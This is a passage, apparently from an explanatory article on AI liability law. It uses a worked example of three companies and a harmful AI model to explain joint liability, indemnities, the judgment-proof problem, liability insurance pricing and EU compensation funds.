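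|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | 20 | 5 | 30 | 55 |
| Joint liability, with Cedar's shortfall divided between the others | 38 | 5 | 57 | 100 |
| The same, but Dogwood has promised to cover Birch's losses | 15 | 5 | 80 | 100 |
| Cedar has insurance for its full share | 20 | 50, from its insurer | 30 | 100 |

Cedar owes $50 million and can pay only $5 million. If each company owes only its own share, the patients lose the other $45 million. With joint liability, they could collect everything from Birch, which would then seek repayment. The second row assumes that Birch and Dogwood divide the shortfall in proportion to their responsibility, so Birch pays another $18 million and Dogwood another $27 million. American states differ on which rule applies, and in the EU, national law determines how companies divide the cost.

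The indemnity in the third row bankrupts Dogwood, and Birch still has to pay $15 million. If Cedar had given Birch the same indemnity, Birch could have recovered no more than Cedar's $5 million.

The example also shows why Cedar may take too little care. Suppose a yearly test of its model costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of this accident from 1% a year to 0.5%. A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of the test with:

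(fall in the chance of an accident) × (its share of the damages or its assets, whichever is smaller)

If Cedar could pay its full share, it would run the test, which would save it 0.5% of $50 million, or $250,000 a year. But Cedar cannot lose more than $5 million, so the test would save it only $25,000 a year. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If the accident caused $10 billion of damage, the test would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but still save Cedar only $25,000.

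Joint liability can correct part of this. In the second row, Dogwood expects to pay $57 million after an accident, so Cedar's test is worth $285,000 a year to Dogwood, which would gain by paying for it. If each company owed only its own share, the test would be worth $150,000 a year to Dogwood and $100,000 to Birch, and neither would pay for it alone. However, Dogwood would pay for the test only if it knew the test was needed.

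### What insurance could change

An insurer with enough money could pay Cedar's share and also give Cedar a reason to run the test. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a policy that covers $50 million against a 1% yearly risk should cost $500,000 a year. If the test halves the risk, the price should fall to $250,000, so Cedar would save $250,000 by spending $200,000 on the test. The insurer would have to check that Cedar ran the test, because otherwise an insured company has even less reason to be careful.

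Cedar would probably not buy this policy voluntarily, because without insurance its own expected loss is only 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a year. A law would have to require the insurance, or Birch and Dogwood would have to make it a condition of doing business. Some small firms could not afford it. That would be reasonable if the price reflected the danger of their products, but insurers have few past cases from which to estimate that danger. If the true risk were 0.1% rather than 1%, Cedar would be paying ten times the fair price.

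Frontier risks are also hard to insure because one weakness can harm every customer at once. An insurer that covered 500 hospitals or their suppliers could face all the claims on the same day. It would probably limit what it pays or exclude the largest events. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion disaster. Reed Smith advises companies to check the exclusions in their existing policies before the new EU rules apply.

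The Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for losses that no company or insurer can cover. A fund paid for by AI companies could help patients after Cedar went bankrupt. But if every company paid the same fee, Cedar would still have no financial reason to test its model, so the fee would have to be lower for companies that could show good test results.
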